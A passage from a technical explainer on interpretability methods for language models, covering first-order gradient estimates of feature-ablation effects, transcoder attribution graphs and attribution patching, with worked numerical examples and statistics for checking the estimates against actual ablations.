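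They then looked for prompts on which L0H2 would seem important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit for the preference for "bottom" over "top". But the credit hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, so the head's contribution could not have depended on the cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the credit of other heads that scored highly on these prompts.

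This test compares attributions in two runs. It shows that L0H2's apparent contribution is nearly constant, so the head's direct effect is close to zero when the reference value comes from another prompt. It does not measure the total effect on the model's logits of setting the head to zero. The evidence also covers only one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues say it remains to be seen how common such erasure is. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions average out, and also measuring total effects by intervention.

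### Extending the calculation with transcoders

Following the contribution through later attention layers would catch most of this erasure. A head's output is a sum of linear transformations of the streams it attends to, weighted by the attention pattern. If we hold the attention pattern and the normalization scales at their values on the prompt, the head is a linear function of those streams, and the MLPs are the only nonlinear layers left.

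Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, deal with the MLPs by replacing them with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again as a sum of a few features. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction e, whose dot product with the MLP's input, plus a bias, gives the feature's activation if the result is positive. An earlier feature with activation a and decoder direction d therefore contributes

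a × (d · e)

to the later feature's input when both are at the same position. The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only a changes. For a path through an attention head, one first applies the head's value and output matrices to d, then multiplies by the attention weight between the two positions. For a path to a logit, u / s takes the place of e.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how informative these connections are by trying to work out what randomly chosen features in GPT-2-small represent without seeing the text that activates them. One feature received contributions from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the examples that activate it most strongly confirmed this. The result supports the connections they traced but doesn't show how accurately the contributions predict the effects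 of ablation.

The calculation is linear only from one feature to the next. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, note that each feature still contains a ReLU, so an effect that passes through several features need not be linear. In GPT-2-small, they traced a feature that is active inside square brackets to an earlier feature for opening brackets. At one point after a nested pair had closed, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the later feature's activation, while negative contributions, mainly from a closing-bracket feature, offset the excess. The linear estimate is therefore that removing the opening-bracket feature would lower the later feature's activation by 314%, but the ReLU limits the actual drop to 100%.

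### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach using cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths from input to output, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features that pass along the same information. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

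Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute for the model for each prompt. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features, freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales, and add error terms for what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The substitute's output then matches the model's exactly on the unaltered prompt. An attribution graph shows the linear contribution of every active feature to every later active feature and to the logits.

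One way to combine direct and indirect paths is to take the absolute value of each contribution and divide it by the total of the absolute values going into the same target. Suppose feature P supplies 20% of the input to a logit and 50% of the input to feature Q, and Q supplies the other 80% of the logit's input. P's influence on the logit is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. In matrix form, if A holds these shares, the total influence over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Because of the absolute values, influence has no sign, and paths that cancel each other are added together. Influence can help find important features, but it doesn't estimate the signed effect of ablating them.

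Freezing attention also leaves out any effect a feature has on where the model attends, so a feature that matters only because it directs attention has an estimated effect of zero. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after option B, but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

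Inactive features don't appear in the graph either. For example, features for familiar names suppress the model's "can't answer" features. When the model answers correctly, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so by default the graph omits this suppression.

### Testing the graphs in the original model

The error terms guarantee that the substitute matches the model on the unaltered prompt, so this match is not evidence for the graph. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

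The more informative tests change features in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence over all paths predicted the size of the change best, followed by the feature's direct contribution to the logit and then its activation. For effects between features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the later feature's activation.

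Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the substitute and in the original model and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got much worse over further layers, particularly in the size of the changes. They suspect this is partly because the substitute doesn't recompute the normalization scales.

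Even these numbers come from a lenient test. The experiments also kept the original model's attention patterns frozen, so they can't detect errors caused by ignoring changes in attention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm a direct connection between two features, so the real test is whether effects continue through further features as predicted.

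Their case studies broadly passed this test. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give, and left the estimate of the sum's rough size mostly intact. But reversing the features for a final 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. In many experiments, setting features to zero did not change the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to negative multiples of their original activations. They also generally chose the layer range that produced the largest effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the connections than for their size.

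### When the weights are enough

The weights alone are often enough to estimate which tokens a late feature promotes. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) examine how GPT-2-small completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They estimated the effects of neurons in the second-to-last MLP from their output weights, then measured the direct effects by changing only the path from each neuron to the logits. The results differed only in magnitude. Both methods exclude the last layer, so their agreement supports the estimate of the direct effect but doesn't show how the last layer uses the neurons' output.

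Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same MLP with transcoder features and found one whose direct effect was an almost equal increase for every year. Yet in ablation, performance dropped sharply when they added this feature to the set they kept. A uniform increase can't directly change the preference among years, so the drop probably came from the small differences between years, the last layer or the normalization.

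For a last-layer feature, the direct effect on a logit difference is a good estimate of the ablation effect if removing the feature barely changes the normalization scale. One can check this by recomputing the scale without the feature, which takes no extra forward pass. In earlier layers, a large direct effect is a reason to ablate the feature, but a feature with a small direct effect can still affect the output through later layers. Screening earlier-layer features therefore requires an estimate that includes the later layers, which the gradient provides.

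## Estimating the effect from a gradient

The gradient at a feature's layer accounts for both direct and indirect paths to the output score. It also includes the effects of changes in attention patterns and normalization scales, which attribution graphs hold fixed. But it describes the model only at its unaltered activations, which ablation changes.

### Deriving the formula

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus terms in higher powers of that distance. Applied to the score F, with activations H and an edit Δ, it gives

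F(H + Δ) = F(H) + Δ · ∇F(H) + terms in the square and higher powers of Δ

Dropping the higher terms and rearranging gives the estimate stated earlier, −Δ · ∇F(H). For one feature ablated at one position, Δ is (r − a)d at that position and zero elsewhere, so only the gradient g there matters:

first-order estimate = (a − r) × (g · d)

The dot product g · d, which we can call the feature's gradient, is the rate at which the score changes with the feature's activation, because raising the activation by a small amount t adds td to the stream. The vector g is the same for every feature at that position, so one backward pass is enough for all of them.

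For small edits, the largest dropped term is proportional to (a − r)², so halving the edit cuts the error to about a quarter. For large edits, the error can be of any size. When Nanda tested the approximation on GPT-2-small, it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda attributes this to normalization, which makes whether an edit counts as small depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. A single SAE feature is usually a small part of the stream, so the estimate is more likely to be accurate, but editing a strongly active feature can still be too large a change.

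### The procedure

1. Fix the score, the reference value and the token positions to edit. The score's gradient must not vanish on the unaltered run.
2. Run the unmodified model on the prompt. Store the stream at the SAE's layer and use the encoder to compute each feature's activation a at each position.
3. If the reference value comes from a paired prompt, run the model on that prompt too and store the activations there as r.
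4. Backpropagate from the score to the stored stream, which gives a vector g for each position. The gradient needed here is with respect to the activations. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.
5. At each position, take the dot product of g with the decoder direction of every feature whose activation differs from its reference value, and multiply by a − r.
6. Add up each feature's estimates over the edited positions.
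7. Repeat for the other prompts and average the results.

When the reference value is zero, a quick sum can reveal coding mistakes. The stream x is the sum of the feature contributions, the bias b and the error term e, so the estimates for all features at a position, plus g · b and g · e, must add up to g · x. This holds however nonlinear the model is, so passing the check doesn't show that the first-order approximation is accurate.

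### From pruning to attribution patching

Researchers used the product of an activation and a gradient before they studied SAE features. Some pruning methods, which shrink a network by deleting its least useful parts, use this product to estimate how much the loss would change if a neuron's output were set to zero. Gradient-times-input saliency applies the same product to a network's input. In an image classifier, it estimates how much each pixel contributes to a class score by multiplying the pixel's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel.

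In 2023 Nanda applied the same approximation to activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a language model into another, and called the result attribution patching. One of Nanda's examples is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2-small completes with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Activation patching from the first run into the second measures how much the logit of "Mary" rises relative to that of "John". Attribution patching estimates this rise by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient from the second run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations. Nanda calculates that covering every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 30,000 times less compute with attribution patching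 than with activation patching.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of links between components, such as the link from one attention head to a later one. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, they compared their ranking of links with the results of an automated search that patches links one at a time. The estimates identified the links in those circuits better than the search did on two of the tasks.

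However, the estimates predicted the measured effects poorly, explaining only 27% of their variance (R² = 0.27) on a task about completing Python documentation. An estimate can therefore help sort components even when it gets their effects badly wrong. But it is uncertain how well the estimates sorted components here, because they were judged against handmade circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are an imperfect standard.

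### A worked example

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0, 1). The rest of the model turns their activations into the score

F = 4 tanh(0.5a₁ + 0.25a₂) − 0.5a₂

The function tanh is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 as its input grows. Both features have activation 2, and the reference value is zero.

The input to tanh is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Since tanh(1.5) = 0.905, the score is 4 × 0.905 − 1 = 2.62. The slope of tanh at this point is 1 − 0.905² = 0.181, which gives the two entries of g:

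- Feature 1: 4 × 0.5 × 0.181 = 0.36
- Feature 2: 4 × 0.25 × 0.181 − 0.5 = −0.32

Multiplying each by the activation of 2 gives the estimates, 0.72 and −0.64.

To ablate feature 1, we set a₁ to zero and leave a₂ at 2. The input to tanh falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.85. Ablating feature 2 lowers the input to 1 but also removes the −0.5a₂ term, so the score rises to 3.05.

| Feature | Gradient | Estimate | Score after ablation | Ablation effect |
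|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 3.05 | −0.43 |

Both estimates have the right sign, but the first is less than half the ablation effect and the second is about one and a half times it. The flattening of tanh causes both errors. At an input of 1.5, tanh is fairly flat, so the score responds weakly to small changes in feature 1. Removing feature 1 lowers the input to a steeper part of the curve, and the feature's gradient rises from 0.36 to 1.57, but the estimate uses 0.36 for the whole change.

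Feature 2 affects the score through a linear term and through tanh. The linear term contributes −1, which the estimate matches exactly. The contribution through tanh is 0.57, but the estimate is only 0.36 because of the same flattening. Underestimating this positive contribution makes the estimated total too negative. As a result, the two features appear to matter about equally in the estimates, while ablation shows that feature 1 matters about four times as much.

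With stronger saturation, the estimate can be near zero even when ablating the feature has a large effect. If feature 1 had an activation of 10, its estimate would be about 0.001, but its ablation effect would be 2.15. *AtP* describes two failure modes that cause such false negatives in language models.

The estimate can also be too large if the edit starts on a steep part of the curve and ends on a flat one. Syed and colleagues found this pattern for the links with the most overestimated effects. As they gradually moved a link's activation towards its value on the other prompt, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

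For the same reason, the gradient has to come from the run that the experimenter edits. Suppose we start without feature 1 and estimate the effect of restoring it, as attribution patching does in Nanda's example. The gradient at a₁ = 0 is 1.57, so the estimate is 2 × 1.57 = 3.15, compared with 0.72 for removing the feature. The actual change in the score is 1.77 in both cases, an increase when the feature is restored and a decrease when it is removed.

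### The gradient alone and the gradient times the activation

The gradient alone estimates the effect of adding a unit of a feature, while the gradient times the activation estimates what the feature contributes now, so the two can rank features in opposite orders:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Effect of adding one unit | Contribution now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

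Feature A is the better candidate for steering, and feature B for ablation. Guo and colleagues use the same formula for both interventions, multiplying the edit by the gradient. In steering, the experimenter chooses the size of the edit and can use the same size for every prompt, whereas in ablation the feature's activation determines the size.

An inactive feature has an estimate of zero only if the reference value is zero. If the reference value is feature A's average activation, 0.5, the feature's estimate is (0 − 0.5) × 2 = −1. The feature's absence from this prompt lowers the score compared with a prompt on which it has its average activation.

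The gradient alone also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If a feature's decoder direction is doubled in length and its activations are halved, its contributions to the stream stay the same. The feature's gradient doubles, but the product of gradient and activation doesn't change. The gradients of different features are therefore comparable only if their decoder directions have the same length.

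### Adding over positions and layers

A feature has its own activation and gradient at each position. Most positions come before the one where the model makes its prediction, and their gradients reflect what later attention layers carry forward from them. Adding up a feature's estimates over positions can hide large effects of opposite sign. For example, estimates of 0.9 on one word and −0.7 on another add up to 0.2. This total is the right estimate for ablating the feature everywhere, but the separate estimates are more useful for finding where the model uses the feature.

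Estimates for features in the same layer can also be added to give a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating them together. Nanda points out that this fails across layers. Suppose the model is linear and a feature in layer 3 affects the score only by activating a feature in layer 8. If removing either one lowers the score by 1, each has an estimate of 1 and the sum is 2, but removing both lowers the score by only 1. The gradient in layer 3 already includes every effect that passes through layer 8, so adding the two estimates counts the same effect twice.

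### Averaging over prompts

How to average a feature's estimates over prompts depends on whether the prompts share a layout. In Marks and colleagues' prompts about subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is always in the same position, so they average the feature's estimates separately at each position. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond across prompts, so they first add up the feature's estimates over all positions in each prompt and then average the totals.

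Guo and colleagues average a feature's effect only over prompts with the same task, answer and length, which avoids mixing prompts on which the feature plays different roles. If a feature raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero, although it changes the score on every prompt. Averaging the absolute values as well would reveal such a feature.

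One has to multiply the activation by the gradient on each prompt and then average the products, because multiplying the average activation by the average gradient generally gives a different number.

Suppose a feature is active on one of ten prompts, with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.5, and both are zero on the other nine. The estimate is 5 on the active prompt and zero on the rest, so the average is 0.5. But multiplying the average activation, 1, by the average gradient, 0.05, gives 0.05, a tenth of the correct figure.

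The missing 0.45 is the covariance between activation and gradient, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Guo and colleagues split the average effect of zero ablation in this way. With the sign convention used here, and γ for the feature's gradient at a given position, the split is

average estimate = sum over positions of [mean(a) × mean(γ) + cov(a, γ)]

With a fixed reference value r, mean(a) − r replaces mean(a), and the covariance stays the same. Steering with a fixed edit has no covariance term, so the average gradient is sufficient.

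For a feature ablated at one position, Guo and colleagues also derive how large the covariance is relative to the product of the means:

|covariance| / |product of means| = |correlation| × CV(a) × CV(γ)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. In the example, the activation has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and the gradient has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Both CVs are 3 and the correlation is 1, so the covariance is nine times the product of the means.

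This problem is worse for SAE features because they are rarely active. A feature with the same activation whenever it is active has a coefficient of variation of 3 if it is active on 10% of prompts, about 10 if it is active on 1%, and about 32 if it is active on 0.1%. Even a weak correlation between activation and gradient can then make their covariance larger than the product of their means. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the covariance was larger for a substantial share of the selected features.

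The covariance can also be negative. If a feature has activation 1 and gradient 1 on half the prompts, and activation 3 and gradient 0.2 on the rest, the average estimate is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The product of the averages is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the covariance is −0.4. Saturation produces this pattern, because the score responds less to a feature that is already strongly active.

Averaging correctly doesn't remove the error of the linear approximation. In one of Guo and colleagues' small examples, an activation a is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the score is a²/4. When a is 2, the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is 2. The estimate is 0 on the other prompts, so the average is 1, half of which comes from the covariance between the activation and the gradient. Ablation lowers the score from 1 to 0 on the prompts where a is 2 and changes nothing on the others, so the average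 ablation effect is 0.5.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use these estimates to find what they call a sparse feature circuit, a small network of linked features that accounts for a behaviour. For Pythia-70M, they trained 19 SAEs, one for the token embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. By their figures, about 1,860 features across the 19 SAEs are active on an average token, so a ten-token prompt has more than 18,000 active feature-position pairs.

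On the agreement tasks, each prompt has a paired prompt in which the subject has the other grammatical number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score compares the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. A feature's reference value is its activation on the paired prompt, or zero when no natural pair exists. The effects of the SAEs' error terms are estimated too, so the circuit shows how much of the behaviour the features leave unexplained.

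Their code replaces each activation x with the sum of its feature contributions, bias and error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the feature activations part of the computation, so backpropagation produces their gradients. The code computes the error term as x minus the reconstruction. If backpropagation treats the error term as a function of the features, a change in a feature's activation changes the reconstruction and the error term by equal and opposite amounts, so every feature's gradient is zero.

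Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error term as a constant during backpropagation. This disrupts the gradients for earlier layers, so they copy the gradient from the rebuilt activation to the original one. They note that one can also leave the model unchanged and take the dot product of the stream's gradient with each decoder direction, as in the procedure above.

After averaging over prompts, they keep every feature or error term whose estimate exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They then estimate the links between those that remain. In the simplest case, the estimate for a link from an earlier feature to a later one is a product of three numbers:

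link estimate = (a − r of the earlier feature) × (change in the later feature per unit of the earlier one) × (change in the score per unit of the later one)

If the earlier feature's activation is 3 and its reference value is 1, each unit of it raises the later feature by 0.5, and each unit of the later feature raises the score by 0.4, the estimate is (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The factor of 0.5 is a gradient from a backward pass that starts at the later feature. This path includes the later feature's encoder, so a link into a feature that is inactive on the original prompt has an estimate of zero.

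The link between residual-stream features in neighbouring layers should exclude any effect that passes through the attention and MLP features in between, because those features have their own links. Suppose increasing the earlier feature by one unit raises the later one by 0.5 in total. The same increase raises an MLP feature by 0.6, and each unit of that MLP feature raises the later feature by 0.5. The route through the MLP accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the total, which leaves 0.2 for the direct link.

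To test the circuits, Marks and colleagues set everything outside them to its average value and measured how much of the score remained on new prompts. About 100 features and error terms were enough to preserve most of it in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to preserve half. The comparison somewhat favours the feature circuits, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, where features tend to respond to specific words that the new prompts didn't contain.

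These results are only indirect evidence for the first-order estimate, because Marks and colleagues selected the features in these experiments with integrated gradients, which takes more compute. They used it because they found that the first-order estimate was accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

They also tried the method on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. The circuit for its predictions contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, mostly by looking at the text that activated them. Ablating all 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers then matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4%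 and close to the 50% expected by chance. The search had therefore found features that mattered as a group, but ablating them together doesn't show whether the estimate for any one of them was right.

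## Ablating the features and measuring the agreement

To check the estimate for a feature, one ablates that feature alone, using the same output score, reference value and token positions as the estimate. If the estimate uses a reference value of zero but the ablation uses an average, the two will generally differ, even in a linear model.

### Checking the code

Passing the stream through the ablation code without changing any activation is a useful check for coding mistakes before a long run of ablations. This should reproduce the original score, because the feature contributions, the bias and the error term add up to the original stream.

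A very small edit should also match its estimate closely. Suppose a feature has activation 5 and an estimated effect of 1.5. Lowering the activation by 1%, to 4.95, should lower the score by about 0.015. If the score rises instead, or falls by twice as much, the likely cause is a reversed sign or a decoder direction with the wrong length. If the small edit matches its estimate but the full ablation doesn't, the mismatch probably comes from the linear approximation rather than a bug in the code.

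Rounding can hide small effects. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the model stores its logits in this format, an ablation that should lower a logit from 20 to 19.95 leaves it at 20. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring values near 20 are about two millionths apart.

### Which features to ablate

With enough compute, one can ablate every active feature at every position. Otherwise, a good plan is to ablate the features with the largest estimates and a random sample of the rest.

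Ablating only the top features, which are the ones a study will go on to discuss, would almost certainly leave out cases like the saturated feature in the tanh example, which had an estimate of about 0.001 and an ablation effect of 2.15.

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 feature-position pairs, and we call an effect large if its absolute value is above 0.5. We ablate the 100 pairs with the largest estimates and find 40 large effects. These could be all the large effects on the prompt or only a fraction of them, so we also ablate 200 pairs chosen at random from the remaining 1,900 and find 2 large effects. At that rate, the 1,900 pairs contain about 19, so the 100 pairs with the largest estimates include 40 of about 59 large effects, or 68%.

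This figure is rough because it depends on only two pairs. Even if we had found no large effects in the random sample, there could still be as many as 26 among the 1,900 at the 95% confidence level.

Most estimates are close to zero, so a random sample will contain few pairs with mid-sized estimates. To cover the whole range, we can group the pairs by the absolute size of their estimates and sample from each group. When computing overall statistics, we then weight each result by the number of pairs it represents. If we ablate 200 of the 1,900 pairs in one group and all of the top 100, each result from the first group has a weight of 9.5 and each result from the top 100 has a weight of 1.

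When the reference value is zero, the comparison should exclude inactive features. Their estimates and effects are both exactly zero, so including them would add thousands or millions of perfect matches that don't test the approximation.

The comparison should also match the claim. If an estimate is 0.5 too high on one prompt and 0.5 too low on another, the errors cancel and the average over the two prompts is exactly right. That is enough to support a claim about the feature's average effect, but not a claim about its effect on either prompt.

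### Plotting the results

A plot of each feature's estimated effect on the horizontal axis against its ablation effect on the vertical axis shows several kinds of error. Accurate estimates lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. Features that the estimate missed lie near the vertical axis, far from the origin, and features with greatly overestimated effects lie near the horizontal axis. Estimates in the top left and bottom right have the wrong sign. If the points follow a straight line through the origin that is steeper or flatter than the diagonal, the estimates are wrong by a common factor.

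A few large effects can leave all the other points bunched together at the centre, so a second plot of that region is often useful. Colouring the points by layer or token position can reveal errors that affect only part of the model.

### What each statistic misses

The following five features show why a single statistic isn't enough. Relative error is the difference between the estimate and the effect, divided by the absolute value of the effect.

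| Feature | Estimate | Ablation effect | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 250% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 167% |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 200% |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 150% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Here it is 0.98, but only because of feature 1. Among the other four features, it is −0.98.

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the features, from most positive to most negative. It is 0 here because the mistakes among features 2 to 5 cancel out the correct placement of feature 1. The signs agree for only one of the five features.

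The estimates correctly identify the one feature that dominates the score, and the other four effects may be too small to matter. But the estimates would be almost useless for sorting the features into those that raise the score and those that lower it. Weighting each feature by the absolute size of its effect raises the sign agreement from 20% to 83%, because feature 1 accounts for 4.0 of the total absolute effect of 4.8. Reporting both figures shows that the errors are confined to small effects.

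Some studies correlate the absolute values of the estimates with those of the effects, which ignores sign errors. In the example, this raises the Spearman correlation from 0 to 0.76.

Neither correlation is affected by an error of scale. If every estimate were ten times the ablation effect, both correlations would still be 1, but the slope of the best-fit line for predicting the effect from the estimate would be 0.1. In the example the slope is 0.78, again mostly because of feature 1. A slope below 1 doesn't prove that the estimates are generally too large, because random errors in the estimates also lower the slope.

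A study that reports R² should define it. R² often means the square of the Pearson correlation, which measures how well the estimates fit the effects after the best rescaling and shift. It can also mean 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the effects from their mean, which measures the fit of the unadjusted estimates. These definitions give 0.96 and 0.87 for the five features, but they can differ far more. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates are 2, 4 and 6, the first gives 1 and the second gives −6.

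Top-k overlap is the number of features that are among both the k largest estimates and the k largest effects, by absolute value. In the example, the overlap is 1 out of 1 for k = 1 and 1 out of 2 for k = 2. This statistic suits a search for important features, but it does not distinguish a feature that just misses the list from one at the bottom. It also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is k²/n for two unrelated lists of k features out of n. This is 0.8 for the top two of five and 0.1 for the top ten of a thousand.

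Relative error matters when a study uses the sizes of the estimates, not just their ranking. The median relative error in the example is 167%. Tiny effects can inflate this figure. An estimate of 0.02 for an effect of 0.001 is wrong by 1,900%, yet both numbers are negligible. Dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute effects avoids this problem and gives 2.5 / 4.8, or 52%.

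Features on the same prompt tend to have related errors, because all features at a position share the same gradient vector and pass through the same later layers. A thousand ablations on two prompts therefore provide much less evidence about new prompts than a thousand ablations on a hundred prompts. Confidence intervals should account for this, which can be done by resampling whole prompts instead of individual features.

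### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

In an early demonstration on a large production model in 2024, Templeton and colleagues ablated every feature active in the middle layer on the prompts about John and Kobe Bryant.

The ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with the first-order estimates, which multiply the activation by the gradient, but only about 0.12 with the activations alone.

The top features for the Kobe Bryant prompt show the same improvement. Eight of the ten features with the largest estimates were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers were the top five by both estimate and ablation, though in a different order. The Los Angeles feature ranked only 162nd by activation, so someone reading through the features in that order would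 probably never have reached it.

Activation did somewhat better on the prompt about John. Excluding features that respond to the start of the sequence, the most active feature was the one for wanting to be alone, which also had the largest estimate. But of the next two, one responded to the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and the other to the word "alone". The sadness feature, which was among the top two by both estimate and ablation, wasn't among the three most active.

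For the question about the team's biggest rival, Templeton and colleagues scored the continuation "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had only small effects.

This is useful evidence about what the features do, but it doesn't measure how accurate the estimates are. The California feature's effect may have been small because the feature was less active on this prompt, not because the later layers used it less.

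The results are encouraging, but they cover only one layer and two prompts, one of which Templeton and colleagues describe as somewhat cherry-picked, so they are a narrow basis for a general claim about accuracy. On some other prompts, the leading features mostly represented the model's output or low-level details of the input, with no interesting steps in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that most of the relevant computation on those prompts happens before or after the middle layer. The estimates may still have been accurate on those prompts, since a feature's effect can be estimated correctly even when the feature reveals little about the model's reasoning.

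The correlation also leaves room for substantial errors. A Pearson correlation of 0.81 would leave about a third of the variance in the ablation effects unexplained, and doubling every estimate would not change it.

### Results from other models

Syed and colleagues found much weaker agreement for links between components, with an R² of 0.27 and a best-fit line with a slope of 0.531. They made this comparison only on the Python documentation task, because patching every link in GPT-2-small would have taken too much compute.

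The slope of 0.531 and the R² of 0.27 together suggest that the slope is below 1 because the estimates often disagreed with the effects. Syed and colleagues instead conclude from the slope that the estimates made links look about twice as important as they were. The slope of a regression line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so if both figures come from the same ordinary regression, the ratio is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02. The estimates and effects were therefore spread out about equally, and halving every estimate would not have fixed the disagreement.

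The estimates could still narrow the search. Syed and colleagues used them to discard unimportant links, then patched the remaining links one at a time, and recovered the known circuit better than with the estimates alone.

Marks and colleagues came to prefer integrated gradients through a comparison that covered SAE features and error terms throughout Pythia-70M. They used 30 prompts in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Their plots had one point for each feature or error term at each position in each prompt.

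They don't summarize the comparison in a single correlation, which could easily have hidden the underestimates in the first MLP and the early residual stream. If accurate estimates in the later layers greatly outnumber poor ones in the early layers, the overall correlation may be high even though the method fails where researchers most need it.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports the closest agreement, based on 303 single-feature ablations in Pythia-410M. The SAE covers layer 12, halfway through the model, and keeps only the 32 largest feature activations at each token. Picozzi used 18 text contexts to choose 71 features and to fix the output tokens of interest and the direction in which each token's probability should change. Picozzi then set the features to zero, one at a time, in 18 separate groups of contexts,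 where 57 of the 71 were active.

The absolute values of the first-order estimates had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the absolute values of the effects. The estimates therefore ranked the ablations by size of effect nearly perfectly, but this correlation can't reveal errors of sign or scale. It also covers only features that Picozzi had selected beforehand, not every active feature.

Several other figures from the same experiment are easy to mistake for the accuracy of the estimate:

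- The estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.506 with the share of the total probability change that fell on the selected tokens. This share measures how selective an ablation is, which the estimate isn't designed to predict.
- Picozzi reports 0.354 for "sign agreement". This is also a correlation, between the size of the estimate and a measure of whether the selected tokens' probabilities moved in the expected directions. It doesn't mean that 35.4% of the estimates had the right sign.
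- The highest figure, 0.997, belongs to a second-order estimate of how much the whole next-token distribution changes. Picozzi measures this change by the KL divergence, which is at its minimum on the unaltered run, so its first-order estimates would all be zero, as with Li and Janson's measure of damage.

An estimate can predict the size of a feature's effect well but its selectivity badly. For example, suppose ablating feature X changes the probabilities of the selected tokens by 0.02 in total and those of all other tokens by 0.08. For feature Y, the changes are 0.005 and 0.001. X affects the selected tokens four times as much as Y does, but those tokens account for only 20% of X's total effect, compared with 83% of Y's.

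To predict selectivity, Picozzi divides the square of the estimated effect by the predicted disturbance to the whole output. This raises the rank correlation with the selected tokens' share from 0.506 to 0.935. Resampling whole groups of contexts gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.55 for the improvement. But the new measure is much worse at predicting the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.525 instead of 0.987.

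### Why the figures differ

These tests differ in so many ways that their figures don't form a ranking of models or methods.

| Test | What was changed | Reference value | Score | Agreement |
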